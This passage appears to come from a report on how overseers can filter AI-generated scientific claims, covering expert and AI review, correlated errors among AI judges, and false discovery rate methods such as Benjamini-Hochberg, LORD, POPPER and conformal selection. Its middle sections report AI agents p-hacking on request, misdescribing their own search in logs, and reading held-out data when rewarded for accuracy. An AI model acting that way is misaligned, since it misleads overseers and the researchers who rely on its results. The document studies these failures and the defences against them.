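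The ratings also barely predicted which ideas would do well, which is a bigger problem for anyone using them as a filter. The correlation between overall ratings before and after was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. With only 24 AI ideas, the true correlation for them could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.3, but even 0.3 would make ratings a weak filter. Newer models may well produce better ideas than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did, but that would not make the experts better at telling good ideas from bad.

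A much larger study collected expert ratings but has no test results to compare them with. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate hypotheses that 26 language models had generated from the scientists' own recent papers. They received 25,139 sets of ratings from 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more probable and less novel, and were more willing to adopt them. This preference may be partly justified, because the scientists had already studied those questions and might have known that a similar hypothesis held up. Still, a filter built on their ratings would tend to discard surprising claims.

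AI judges reproduced these ratings poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research, all from 2025, never correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any measure, and gave most hypotheses similar, fairly good marks. Bao and colleagues then trained a small open model, Qwen3-14B, on the ratings. Given two biology hypotheses, it picked the one the scientist considered more probable 67% of the time, compared with 55% for the best ready-made rating model. The trained model has learned to predict which claims scientists believe, so it helps an overseer only as far as those beliefs are right.

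Human reviewers often disagree too. Using 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, Bao and colleagues found that two reviewers agreed on which of two submissions was better only 61% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. If each rating is a shared judgment of quality plus individual error, and both follow bell curves, 61% implies that the error variance is about twice the variance in quality. An overseer should then move a single reviewer's score toward the average, keeping about a third of its original distance, or about two thirds for the mean of four reviewers.

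### Prediction markets

Averaging ratings gives every expert equal weight. In a prediction market, people instead buy and sell contracts that pay out if a claim passes its test, so those who are more confident can bet more. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 70 cents, the price implies a probability of about 70% that the claim will pass. *The Verification Bottleneck* proposes combining such markets with statistical thresholds and anomaly detection to decide which AI-generated claims to verify.

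The best evidence comes from attempts to repeat published experiments. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon et al., 2021) pooled four forecasting projects covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences, about half of which replicated. Prediction market prices indicated the right outcome for 73% of the findings. The prices had a correlation of 0.58 with the outcomes, and the average answers in a survey of the experts did almost as well, at 0.56. An overseer who can reach the right experts may therefore get most of the benefit of a market by averaging their probability estimates.

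These experts had more information than the reviewers in Si and colleagues' study, because a published finding comes with data and a p-value, and the p-values helped to predict replication. A market in untested AI claims would probably do worse. It would also be expensive, because it would need enough traders to study each of 1,000 claims. A contract can pay out only if the laboratory tests the claim. If the laboratory tests only the claims with high prices, someone who knows that a low-priced claim is true has little reason to buy it. Testing a few claims at random would give that person a reason to buy.

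### How many errors AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers are far cheaper than experts, and they have improved quickly. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) collected 83 papers containing 91 errors, all acknowledged by the papers' authors and serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3 from April 2025, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of the problems it reported matched a known error. *The Verification Bottleneck* cites the 21% as the current performance of AI, but that figure is out of date.

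Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, ran tests on 29 errors in equations and proofs from the same collection. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of them in a single pass. Google's tool, which divides a paper into segments and spends more computation on the difficult ones, found 90%. The jump from 21% somewhat overstates the progress, because the older figure includes errors such as duplicated images and the newer study used a grader that accepted differently worded descriptions of an error.

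Two studies from November 2026 planted errors in recent papers instead. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, put 100 errors into ten psychology papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71, and the weakest system, a commercial reviewing tool, caught 30. Together the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported every measure they took. Litvak had discarded an earlier set of errors because the models found them too easily, so the 71% partly reflects how hard he made the task.

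In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning papers. They gave three models either a one-sentence request for a referee report or nearly 6,000 words of instructions. The table shows the share of errors each model caught.

| Model | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
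|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 61% | 61% | 64% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 37% | 53% | 44% | 72% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12% | 37% | 11% | 51% |

The detection rate of AI review depends heavily on the model and the prompt, so an overseer has to measure it for the exact setup in use. All three companies now have newer models, which probably catch more.

False alarms are harder to measure, because a real paper may contain real errors that nobody planted. Zubeldia and colleagues had a panel of AI models, helped by software checks, judge the problems that reviewers reported in the unaltered papers. With the long prompt, the panel judged 3% to 6% of the three models' reports clearly false in astrophysics and 11% to 23% in machine learning. Among the stronger systems' reports of mathematical errors, it judged 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. A person checked the panel's verdicts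 on planted errors for one paper and agreed with 127 of 132, but nobody checked its verdicts on false alarms.

Running more AI reviewers catches more errors but also produces more to read. The 11 systems on Litvak's leaderboard made over 3,600 comments on the ten papers. Many were presumably duplicates, and Litvak did not measure how many were correct. Jayaram and colleagues warn of a similar problem with repeated runs. If a model lists ten problems per run and has a 10% chance per run of finding a critical error, a person has to read about 100 reported problems to find one critical error.

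Deciding whether a claim is true is also a different task from finding errors in a paper. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tests it with AI agents that propose, criticize and try to refute claims in biomedicine and simulated statistical experiments, as well as claims of novelty. Adding critics made GPT-4o, from 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, so cautious that they often answered "uncertain" and failed to accept many true claims. In many conditions they accepted nothing, so the share of false claims among those accepted could not be calculated. GPT-5.4, from early 2026, instead accepted nearly everything, and 75% of what it accepted was false. Accepting nearly everything leaves the share of false claims almost unchanged, so the 75% probably reflects the test set more than the model.

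A low base rate limits AI reviewers as it does any other filter. If 10% of claims are true, and a reviewer rejects 70% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones, 25% of the claims that pass are true. The increase from 10% to 25% is useful for choosing what to test, but 25% is far too low to act on a claim without testing it. Rejecting 70% of false claims is also optimistic for biology, where a well-argued claim about a gene can contain no visible error and still be wrong about the cell.

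### When the generator and the reviewer make the same mistakes

A second reviewer helps only if it catches false claims that the first one misses. If two AI reviewers each pass 20% of the 900 false claims and their mistakes are independent, 36 false claims get past both. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, 108 get past both, and if their mistakes are identical, 180 do, the same number as with one reviewer.

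Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that models share more errors when they come from the same developer or are more accurate. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that errors grow more alike as models become more capable, which would make a panel of AI judges less useful over time. Changing the type of judge may not help much. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge when both graded against the same written criteria.

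The problem is probably worst when a model reviews its own work. *Beyond Self-Critique* (2026) argues that a debate between several copies of one base model is little more than self-critique, because the copies gradually come to agree. For every model tested in *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, repeated self-revision increased the share of accepted claims that were false.

The planted-error studies are more encouraging. Pooling helped a great deal in Litvak's study, and Zubeldia and colleagues found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.54 between pairs of reviewing systems. Their results also suggest that consulting evidence outside the model could make reviewers more independent. Their own system, Skepthical, which has to open the papers that a manuscript cites, caught 47% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while no other system caught more than 27%. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code,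 could have looked up the cited papers but never did. Opening the papers gave no advantage in machine learning, where the models seem to know the literature better.

But planted errors can't show how often a generator and its reviewer miss the same errors, because whoever plants an error, human or AI, knows it is there. When an AI system sincerely makes a false claim, it has failed to notice the error, and a reviewer built on a similar model is more likely to miss it too. The overseer can find errors that all the reviewers miss only by testing some of the claims they approved.

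## What the false discovery rate promises about a list of claims

Many experiments produce a p-value, which is the probability of a result at least as strong as the observed one if the claim were false. If a laboratory accepts every claim with a p-value below 5%, the share of those claims that are false depends on the base rate, which the overseer seldom knows. Some statistical procedures instead set the cutoff from the results, so that on average no more than a chosen share of the accepted claims are false, whatever the base rate.

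### Counting the errors on a list

The false discovery proportion is the number of false claims on a list divided by the total number of claims on it, or zero if the list is empty. For the earlier list of 125 accepted claims, 45 of them false, it is 36%. Calculating it requires knowing which claims are false, and it varies by chance from batch to batch. The false discovery rate (FDR) is its expected value, or its average over many repetitions of the exercise. Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, gave drug screening as one reason to control it. A company wants as many candidates as possible, but too many false leads would burden the next stage of testing.

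Before 1995, statisticians mostly controlled the familywise error rate, which is the chance of making any error. The simplest method is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any error among 1,000 tests below 10%, each accepted claim needs a p-value of 0.0001 or less. This is sensible when a single error would ruin the conclusion, such as when a hospital will adopt one treatment from the list, but it is usually too strict for a list of leads. If every claim tested is false, the FDR equals the familywise error rate, because any claims accepted are all errors. Otherwise the FDR can be much lower, so a limit on the FDR can allow more claims to be accepted than the same limit on the familywise error rate.

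### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The overseer chooses a target q, say 10%, and ranks the m p-values from smallest to largest. The threshold for the claim at rank i is i × q/m, so with ten claims and a target of 10%, the thresholds go up in steps of 0.01. The overseer finds the last claim in the ranking whose p-value is at or below its threshold, then accepts that claim and every claim before it.

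| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Meets its own threshold | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | 0.008 | 0.02 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.03 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 0.043 | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| 5 | 0.048 | 0.05 | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 0.066 | 0.06 | No | No |
| 7 | 0.20 | 0.07 | No | No |
| 8 | 0.35 | 0.08 | No | No |
| 9 | 0.60 | 0.09 | No | No |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | No | No |

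The procedure accepts five claims, including the fourth, whose p-value is above its own threshold. Bonferroni accepts only two, because it requires a p-value of 0.01 or less for each claim.

The procedure accepts the fourth claim because it tests the list as a whole, picking the longest list whose estimated share of false claims is within the target. Ten false claims would produce 0.43 p-values below 0.043 on average. On a list of four, that is an estimated error share of about 11%, which is too high. Raising the cutoff to 0.048 increases the expected number of errors to 0.48, but the list now has five claims, so the estimated share falls to 9.6%.

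Benjamini and Hochberg illustrated their procedure with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients, with 15 comparisons of deaths and other events. The trial's report claimed a substantial reduction in deaths, with a p-value of 0.0095. At a 5% target, three of the comparisons are significant under the Bonferroni correction, but the one on deaths is not. Under Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure, four are significant, including the one on deaths.

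The gain is larger with more claims. The next table uses the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 100 of them true. We assume that measurement errors follow a bell curve and that each test has an 80% chance of detecting a true claim at the 5% level, as before.

| Rule | p-value needed | True claims accepted | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything below 5% | 0.05 | 80 | 45 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg at 10% | about 0.005 | 47 | 5 |
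| Bonferroni at 10% | 0.0001 | 11 | 0.1 |

Benjamini-Hochberg removes about 40 false claims from the list, but it also removes 33 true ones. If only 10 of the 1,000 claims were true, the procedure would automatically set a far stricter cutoff to keep false claims off the list, and the laboratory would accept only one or two of the ten true claims.

### What the percentage doesn't tell the overseer

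An FDR of 10% is an average over the whole list, so some accepted claims are more likely to be false than others. In the example with 1,000 claims, a claim with a p-value of 0.0001 has about a 2% chance of being false, while one at the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff has a 25% chance. Statisticians call a single claim's chance of being false its local false discovery rate. Efron's *Rejoinder* (2008) recommends using the FDR to choose the list and the local rate to distinguish between the claims on it. *Comment* (2008), a response to the same work, argues that the local rate, not the p-value, is the fundamental quantity when there are many tests. But the local rate is harder to estimate, because it depends on the base rate and on what results true claims tend to produce.

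The FDR also differs from a validation rate, which is the share of tested claims that passed. A laboratory observes the validation rate, which depends on the follow-up test. Suppose the laboratory retests the 52 accepted claims with an independent test that again passes 80% of true claims and 5% of false ones. About 38 will pass, for a validation rate of 73%, although 90% of the list is true. Someone who counts all 14 failures as false discoveries will overestimate the number of errors almost threefold.

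Finally, the guarantee is for an average over all batches, including those in which the procedure accepts nothing. *Testing Multiple Hypotheses*, a set of notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives an extreme example in which all the claims are false and all the tests are the same test, so the p-values are identical. At a 10% target, the procedure accepts every claim 10% of the time and none the rest of the time. The FDR is exactly 10%, but whenever the procedure accepts any claims, all of them are false. An AI system that submits the same idea in ten different wordings could produce a batch close to this example.

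Storey (2002), in *A direct approach to false discovery rates*, calls the gap between the average over all lists and the average over non-empty lists "quite dangerous". If only one batch in five produces any discoveries, an FDR of 10% allows non-empty lists to be half false on average. Storey prefers to estimate the rate among non-empty lists, which he named the positive false discovery rate. The two rates are almost the same when there are hundreds of claims and dozens of discoveries, so the distinction matters mainly for small batches and poor sources.

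### Related tests and the share of false claims

Benjamini and Hochberg proved their guarantee for independent tests, but tests in one laboratory often share samples, instruments or control groups. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the proof to a form of positive dependence, which roughly means that a stronger result for any false claim must not make strong results for the other claims less likely. Comparing ten drugs with one control group usually meets this condition, because a control group that does unusually badly by chance makes all ten drugs look better. Testing both "this gene speeds up scarring" and "this gene slows it down" on the same data does not meet it, because evidence for one claim counts against the other.

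For any other kind of dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli showed that dividing the target by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m is enough. That sum is 2.93 for ten claims, so a 10% target becomes 3.4%, and the procedure accepts only the first claim in the table. Bonferroni, which also works under any dependence, accepts two, so the correction is a bad choice for ten claims. For 1,000 claims the sum is about 7.5, and the correction is more generous than Bonferroni once the list of accepted claims contains at least eight.

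The original procedure is also stricter than it has to be when many claims are true. Its actual FDR is at most q times the share of claims that are false, so if half the claims are false and the target is 10%, the actual FDR is at most 5%. Storey corrects for this by estimating the share of false claims. The p-values of false claims are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about half of them should be above 0.5. True claims rarely have p-values that large, so doubling the number of p-values above 0.5 estimates the number of false claims.

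In the table, two of the ten p-values are above 0.5, which suggests that about four claims are false. Under that estimate, the expected share of errors on the list of five drops from 9.6% to 3.8%, and the sixth claim can be added, which raises the share to 4.4%. An estimate based on two p-values is nearly worthless. If 450 of 1,000 p-values were above 0.5, the estimate of 900 false claims would be reliable enough to use, and the overseer could also infer that the base rate of true claims is about 10%.

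### Claims that arrive one at a time

Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values before it can accept any claim. An AI system that runs for months produces a stream of claims, and the laboratory may have to decide on each one before the next arrives. According to *PAPRIKA* (2020), the first solution, alpha-investing, treats testing as an investment problem. The overseer starts with a small budget of permitted error, often called alpha-wealth, and spends some of it on each test. The amount spent determines how small the p-value has to be. The overseer earns some of the budget back with each discovery.

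LORD, short for "levels based on recent discovery", is a widely used version. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (Sargsyan, 2025) traces it through five tests with a target of 5% and a starting budget of 0.005.

| Test | p-value | Cutoff | Discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.04784 | 0.00247 | No |
| 3 | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Yes |
| 4 | 0.32467 | 0.00290 | No |
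| 5 | 0.13846 | 0.00093 | No |

LORD spreads the starting budget over all future tests on a fixed schedule, with about 5% going to the first test. The first discovery adds 0.045, which LORD spreads over later tests on the same schedule, so the cutoff for the second test is nine times higher. The second test finds nothing, and the cutoff falls again. The cutoffs never add up to more than 5% of the number of discoveries, or 0.05 if there are none. Since a false claim passes with a probability equal to its cutoff, this total also limits the expected number of false discoveries. After 20 discoveries, the cutoffs add up to at most 1, so we can expect at most about one false discovery.

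The order of the claims matters a great deal here. If the first 99 tests find nothing, the hundredth claim needs a p-value of about 0.000002. A long run of bad claims from an AI system uses up the budget for good claims that come later, so filtering the claims before testing is worthwhile.

SAFFRON reduces this problem by estimating the share of false claims as it goes. According to *SAFFRON* (2018), the method is to LORD what Storey's method is to Benjamini-Hochberg. *Online control of the false discovery rate in biomedical research* (2018) explains that a test whose p-value falls below a preset level, such as 0.5, uses none of the error budget. In return, each discovery adds less back to the budget. The method therefore does better than LORD when many claims are true and their effects are strong. The usual proofs for both methods assume independent p-values, though *Online False Discovery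 Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends them to positive dependence between tests close together in the stream.

Sargsyan built LORD into software for AI-run research and simulated streams of 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true. Accepting every hypothesis with a p-value below 0.05 gave an FDR of 41% and found 64% of the true effects. LORD reduced the FDR to 1.1% but found only 29% of the true effects. In an average run, LORD made about 58 true discoveries and fewer than one false one, compared with about 128 true and 90 false without it.

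Part of that loss comes from deciding immediately. On the same mix of p-values, Benjamini-Hochberg with a 5% FDR target would find about 40% of the true effects, with an actual FDR of 4.5%. An overseer who can wait for a batch of results should usually do so.

### Several experiments on one claim

Broad claims, such as "this gene regulates that immune signal", often need several experiments, and researchers like to look at the results before deciding whether to run another. That is a problem for p-values because someone who keeps adding data and checking until the p-value drops below 5% will reach that threshold far more than 5% of the time, even if the claim is false.

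E-values avoid the problem. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average is at most 1 if the claim is false. It is like the payout on a $1 bet that the claim is true, at odds that don't favor the gambler if the claim is false. A gambler who starts with $1 and bets everything each time ends up with the product of the payouts. If the claim is false, the chance that this product ever reaches $10 is at most 10%. An overseer can therefore multiply the e-values from successive experiments, stop at any point, and accept the claim if the product has reached 10. A false claim has at most a 10% chance of being accepted this way.

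Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, used this idea in POPPER, a system named after the philosopher. One AI agent derives a testable consequence of the claim and designs an experiment that could refute it. A second AI model checks that the consequence is relevant. Another agent carries out the analysis and reports a p-value, which POPPER turns into an e-value with the formula

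e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

With κ = ½, this is 1/(2√p), which gives 0.5 for a p-value of 1 and 5.3 for a p-value of 0.0088.

In one example, POPPER used existing databases, not laboratory experiments, to test the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The first analysis, a search for physical interactions between proteins, gave a p-value of 1, which set the evidence score at 0.5. The second compared gene activity across tissues and gave a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the score to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth, on rare genetic variants, gave a p-value of 0.00047 and brought the score to 30.8, well above the threshold of 10. These figures imply that the failed third analysis halved the score, as a p-value of 1 would have.

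Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of claims, using shuffled data to create false ones. With a permitted error of 10%, it accepted between 8% and 10% of the false claims and between 58% and 64% of the true ones. Combining the p-values by Fisher's method, which assumes independent tests, raised the share of false claims accepted to between 17% and 31%. The guarantee also depends on the AI model. With Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, POPPER accepted 78% of false claims in one set. The most common causes of failure were misread p-values and experiments poorly suited to refuting the claim. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the main model in the study, is also from 2024, and newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes.

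POPPER limits the chance of accepting any given false claim, but not the share of accepted claims that are false. If 10% of 1,000 claims are true, and POPPER accepts 58% of true claims and 8.2% of false ones, it will accept 58 true claims and 74 false ones. More than half of the accepted claims are false, even though the error rate for each claim is within POPPER's limit. Huang and colleagues leave FDR control to future work. *e-GAI* (2025) offers one possible way to add it, with versions of LORD and SAFFRON that take e-values instead of p-values.

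### When the agent picks the analysis after seeing the data

All of these guarantees require valid p-values: a false claim must get a p-value below 5% no more than 5% of the time. In one of Sargsyan's examples, an AI system proposed five ways to improve a program that classifies wines. A common but flawed test, which treated 30 overlapping samples as independent, gave three of the proposals p-values below 0.0001, small enough to pass LORD. A valid test on separate data gave the same three p-values between 0.125 and 1. In a check with no real improvement to find, the flawed test falsely detected one 37% of the time, compared with 4.9% for the valid test.

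A p-value also becomes invalid if the analyst tries several valid tests and reports only the one with the lowest p-value. Human researchers have long done this, which is called p-hacking, and AI agents can do it in minutes. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) simulated a randomized trial of an employment program that had no effect, with 2,000 participants and 18 outcome measures. When asked for a "compelling, defensible finding", an agent running OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna reported a p-value below 0.05 on 97 of 99 datasets. In the same kind of test, GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 did so 54% of the time.

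Picking the best of 18 independent outcomes would give a significant result about 60% of the time, so GPT-6-Luna must have searched more widely, for example across subgroups or statistical models. The agents also tried to correct for the number of tests they had run, but Gunsilius and colleagues found that the corrected results were still invalid, because the agents had chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

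If an agent treats every claim this way, FDR control is useless. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are false and 98% of the false ones have p-values below 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg with a 10% target will accept about 880 of the false claims, and around 90% of the claims it accepts will be false.

The request for a compelling finding surely made the problem worse. Agents also don't always search like this. When Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents real data on minimum wages, Claude Sonnet 5.5 consistently chose the same analysis. Some findings about agents also become outdated quickly. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reported that agents with assigned political beliefs preferred analyses that fit those beliefs. Gunsilius and colleagues reproduced this effect with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but not with Sonnet 5.5 or GPT-6-Luna.

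Still, the pressure to find something is common in practice. In several sessions reported in *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026), an agent that helps with product experiments suggested dropping days with unfavorable results. Standard benchmarks would not detect this because, according to *Fisher-R1* (2026), they score whether an agent's code runs and its answer matches the expected one, but not whether its statistical test suits the data.

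### Held-out data, logs and replays

The most reliable remedy is to let the agent explore one set of data and then run its final analysis, unchanged, on data it has never seen. When Gunsilius and colleagues ran the agents' finished programs on new datasets with no effect, the programs reported significant results only 4.1% to 5.9% of the time, so the analyses themselves were not at fault.

The agent must have no way to reach the held-out data. Sargsyan told Claude Sonnet 4.6 where the held-out file was and rewarded it only for accuracy on that data. Every working program it wrote opened the file. When Sargsyan ran the same programs in an environment without the file, none of them could open it. With ordinary instructions, the model never tried to open it. Testing many claims also requires a lot of held-out data. An agent that sees one result before proposing the next claim can gradually learn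 about the held-out set, so Sargsyan gives each claim its own portion. With 100 claims, each gets only a hundredth of the data.

Preregistration, in which researchers publish their analysis plan before collecting data, serves the same purpose. It works poorly when a language model does the measuring, for instance by judging from food diaries whether people ate less. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out that researchers can run such a model repeatedly before they commit to a plan. As its title suggests, it proposes committing to an analysis that will use a model not yet released.

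A log of every test helps by showing how many were run. If the ten p-values in the first table were the ten smallest of 40, Benjamini-Hochberg would accept one claim instead of five. Sargsyan's software prevents any test from running without being counted against the budget. The team behind the product-experiment agent now audits finished sessions for searches across metrics or time periods. But a log misses choices made without running a test, such as when an agent looks at a chart and decides which outcome to test.

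Gunsilius and colleagues propose a different solution for cases where there is no fresh data. Unlike a human analyst, an agent can start over with no memory of what it found. They rerun it many times on random subsamples of the data and compare how often it picks its original analysis when that analysis looks at least as good as it first did (a) and when it looks worse (b). If the choice doesn't depend on the results, a and b are equal. The corrected p-value is

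corrected p = p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

In one test, an agent working for an imaginary pro-immigration think tank found less support for government help for the unemployed where there were more immigrants (p = 0.0123). The agent had tried six outcomes and kept this one because it had "the clearest negative estimate", but wrote in its log that the search was not driven by results. In the reruns, the agent chose the same analysis in 79 of 500 favorable subsamples and 32 of 500 unfavorable ones. The corrected p-value is 0.030, which is weaker but still significant.

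In the employment simulation, the replay method cut false findings from 98% to 5.1%, using 640 reruns for each analysis, but it also missed more real effects. When the program raised employment by 6.2 percentage points, a test planned in advance found the effect 79% of the time. The agents' own analyses reached significance on 68% of new datasets of the same size, while the replay method did so on 49.5% of the original datasets. The method also assumes that an agent behaves similarly on small and large samples, and it becomes impractical if the agent rarely picks the same analysis twice. New data is the better choice when an overseer can get it.

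### Errors that matter more than others

The FDR counts all false claims equally. A false claim that a dye stains slightly brighter counts as much as a false claim that a drug is safe in pregnancy. In *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values*, Jin and Candès (2022) compute p-values from a model's predictions before any experiment. They consider equal counting reasonable if each selected candidate costs about the same to follow up. Follow-up costs are often similar for molecules in a screen, but not for a mixed list of AI-generated claims.

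Because the FDR counts all claims equally, adding easy claims can also put doubtful ones on the list. If someone adds ten obviously true claims with p-values near zero to the ten in the first table, the sixth claim, with a p-value of 0.066, gets onto the list even though the evidence for it hasn't changed. A source that mixes safe and speculative claims can therefore have a low overall FDR even when most of its speculative claims are false. The overseer can avoid this by controlling the rate separately for each kind of claim.

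Weighted FDR gives each claim a weight and limits the expected share of the list's total weight that belongs to false claims. If one claim on a list of ten is false, the unweighted proportion of false claims is 10%. If that claim has a weight of 30 and the others each have a weight of 1, the weighted proportion is 77%. The overseer has to set the weights before seeing the results, and they are as hard to estimate as the loss from acting on a false claim.

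Even with good weights, an FDR procedure only sorts claims that already have p-values. It doesn't identify which claim to test next, which depends on the value of information. The local false discovery rate is more useful for that choice. The claim at the Benjamini-Hochberg cutoff had a 25% chance of being false. With the earlier stakes, a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, another test is worth most at exactly that probability, even though the claim is already on the accepted list.

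## Selecting from model predictions with a guaranteed error rate

Conformal selection, which Jin and Candès introduced, computes p-values from a model's scores rather than from experiments, so a laboratory does not have to test every claim before applying Benjamini-Hochberg. If an AI system produces 1,000 claims, the laboratory tests only a calibration set, and the overseer then shortlists untested claims while keeping the FDR within a target. Any model can supply the scores, even one whose stated probabilities are badly off.

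### From scores to a shortlist

The basic version has four steps:

1. Fix the scoring model, and the standard a claim must meet to count as true, such as a minimum binding strength.
2. Test a calibration set of n claims that played no part in training the model.
3. For each new claim, count the calibration claims that failed their test but scored at least as high as the new claim. Its p-value is (1 + that number) / (n + 1).
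4. Apply the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure to these p-values.

Suppose the calibration set has 199 claims, and three of those that failed scored at least as high as a new claim. The new claim's p-value is then (1 + 3) / 200, or 0.02.

If the new claim is like the 199 calibration claims, it is equally likely to be any of the 200 claims in the combined set. The chance that it is one of the four highest-scoring false claims is therefore at most 4/200. A false claim gets a p-value of 0.02 or less only if it is one of those four, so the chance that a claim is false and also gets such a p-value is at most 2%.

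Ordinary p-values give a slightly stronger guarantee, because they limit the share of false claims that get low values. With the p-values used here, if half of all claims are false, up to 4% of the false ones could get 0.02 or less. Jin and Candès prove that Benjamini-Hochberg still keeps the FDR within the target.

Conformal prediction, an older technique, does not guarantee a low error rate among the molecules an overseer selects. It gives each molecule a set of possible outcomes that contains the right one at least, say, 90% of the time, and an overseer might shortlist every molecule whose set contains only "active". When Jin and Candès tried this on molecules screened against HIV, about 80% of the shortlisted molecules were inactive, and even at 99% confidence the figure was above 35%. The 90% is an average over all molecules, so it allows 100 errors per 1,000. Only about 30 per 1,000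 were active, so inactive molecules could make up most of the shortlist.

### The shortest possible list

A calibration set of 199 claims can't produce a p-value below 1/200, or 0.005, however high a new claim scores. With 1,000 new claims and a 10% target, the Benjamini-Hochberg threshold rises by 0.0001 with each rank and reaches 0.005 only at rank 50. The procedure therefore selects either nothing or at least 50 claims. It can select exactly 50 only if all of them outscore every failed calibration claim, and it can select 100 if each is outscored by at most one failed calibration claim.

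The minimum exists because the calibration set is too small to rule out a few high-scoring false claims. If 900 of the new claims and about 179 of the calibration claims are false, around five of the 900 will outscore all 179 by chance. Five errors are 10% of a list of 50 but half of a list of ten.

In general, the length of the shortest list is the number of new claims divided by the product of the target and (n + 1), rounded up. The table shows this length for a 10% target.

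| Calibration claims | Smallest p-value | Shortest list from 1,000 claims | Shortest list from 10,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 0.01 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 199 | 0.005 | 50 | 500 |
| 499 | 0.002 | 20 | 200 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 10 | 100 |

Asking an AI system for ten times as many claims thus means testing ten times as many calibration claims to keep the same minimum.

The minimum list size is most limiting when true claims are rare. If only 10 of the 1,000 are true, any list of 50 or more is at least 80% false. To keep the average false share at 10%, the method must return an empty list at least seven times in eight, even if the model ranks all ten true claims at the top. Choi (2026) derives a general limit of this kind for a closely related version of the method in *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*.

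### When old results can stand in for new ones

The guarantee requires the n calibration claims and any one new claim to be exchangeable. This means that, given the scores of the other new claims, every ordering of these n + 1 claims, each paired with its score and its true outcome (known or not), must be equally probable. A laboratory meets this condition if it draws its calibration claims at random from the AI system's list. The condition often fails when laboratories use results they already have, as many prefer to do.

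A model trained on old protein targets may give systematically high scores to molecules for a new one, so that false claims about the new target score higher than the old failures. Jin and Candès name unseen targets as a case their method doesn't cover. *Selection from Hierarchical Data with Conformal e-values* (Lee and Ren, 2026) weakens the condition for data that come in groups, such as targets or hospitals. It requires only that the groups are equally likely to appear in any order, and likewise the claims within each group. One of its methods samples from the groups at random. The other avoids random sampling but usually finds slightly fewer true claims.

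A new target then qualifies if it is like a random draw from the same population of targets as the old ones. But 199 results on four targets give only four examples of how the model does on a target, so they provide far less evidence about a new target than 199 results on 199 targets. If a company picks a target because it is unlike earlier ones, that target doesn't meet even the weaker condition.

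If the only change is a newer AI model for scoring, the overseer can rescore the old calibration claims without running new experiments. The new model must not have learned the results of the old experiments. If it trained on published results, it may give the claims that failed lower scores than it would give new false claims, which makes the new claims look more reliable than they are.

If the system generating the claims has changed, the old calibration set is suspect, since a newer generator may make false claims that are more plausible. Choi shows that a small change can break the guarantee. In his example, 2,000 new claims are compared with 999 failed calibration claims. Of the new claims, 80% are false, and 1.5% of the false ones score higher than anything in the calibration set. At a 10% target, the FDR is at least 82%. This is a worst case, in which every true claim has a very low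 score, but a generator that had learned to get high scores from the scoring model could produce something like it. A larger calibration set makes the problem worse here, because it allows shorter lists, which a few high-scoring false claims can fill.

**Biased calibration sets.** Laboratories mostly test what they expect to work, so their past results contain too many successes. This makes the p-value too small, because the formula counts only the failures that outscore the new claim but divides by the size of the whole calibration set. Suppose 160 of 199 calibration claims were true and 39 were false. A new claim outscored by only three of the false ones gets a p-value of 0.02, although about one false claim in ten would score that well.

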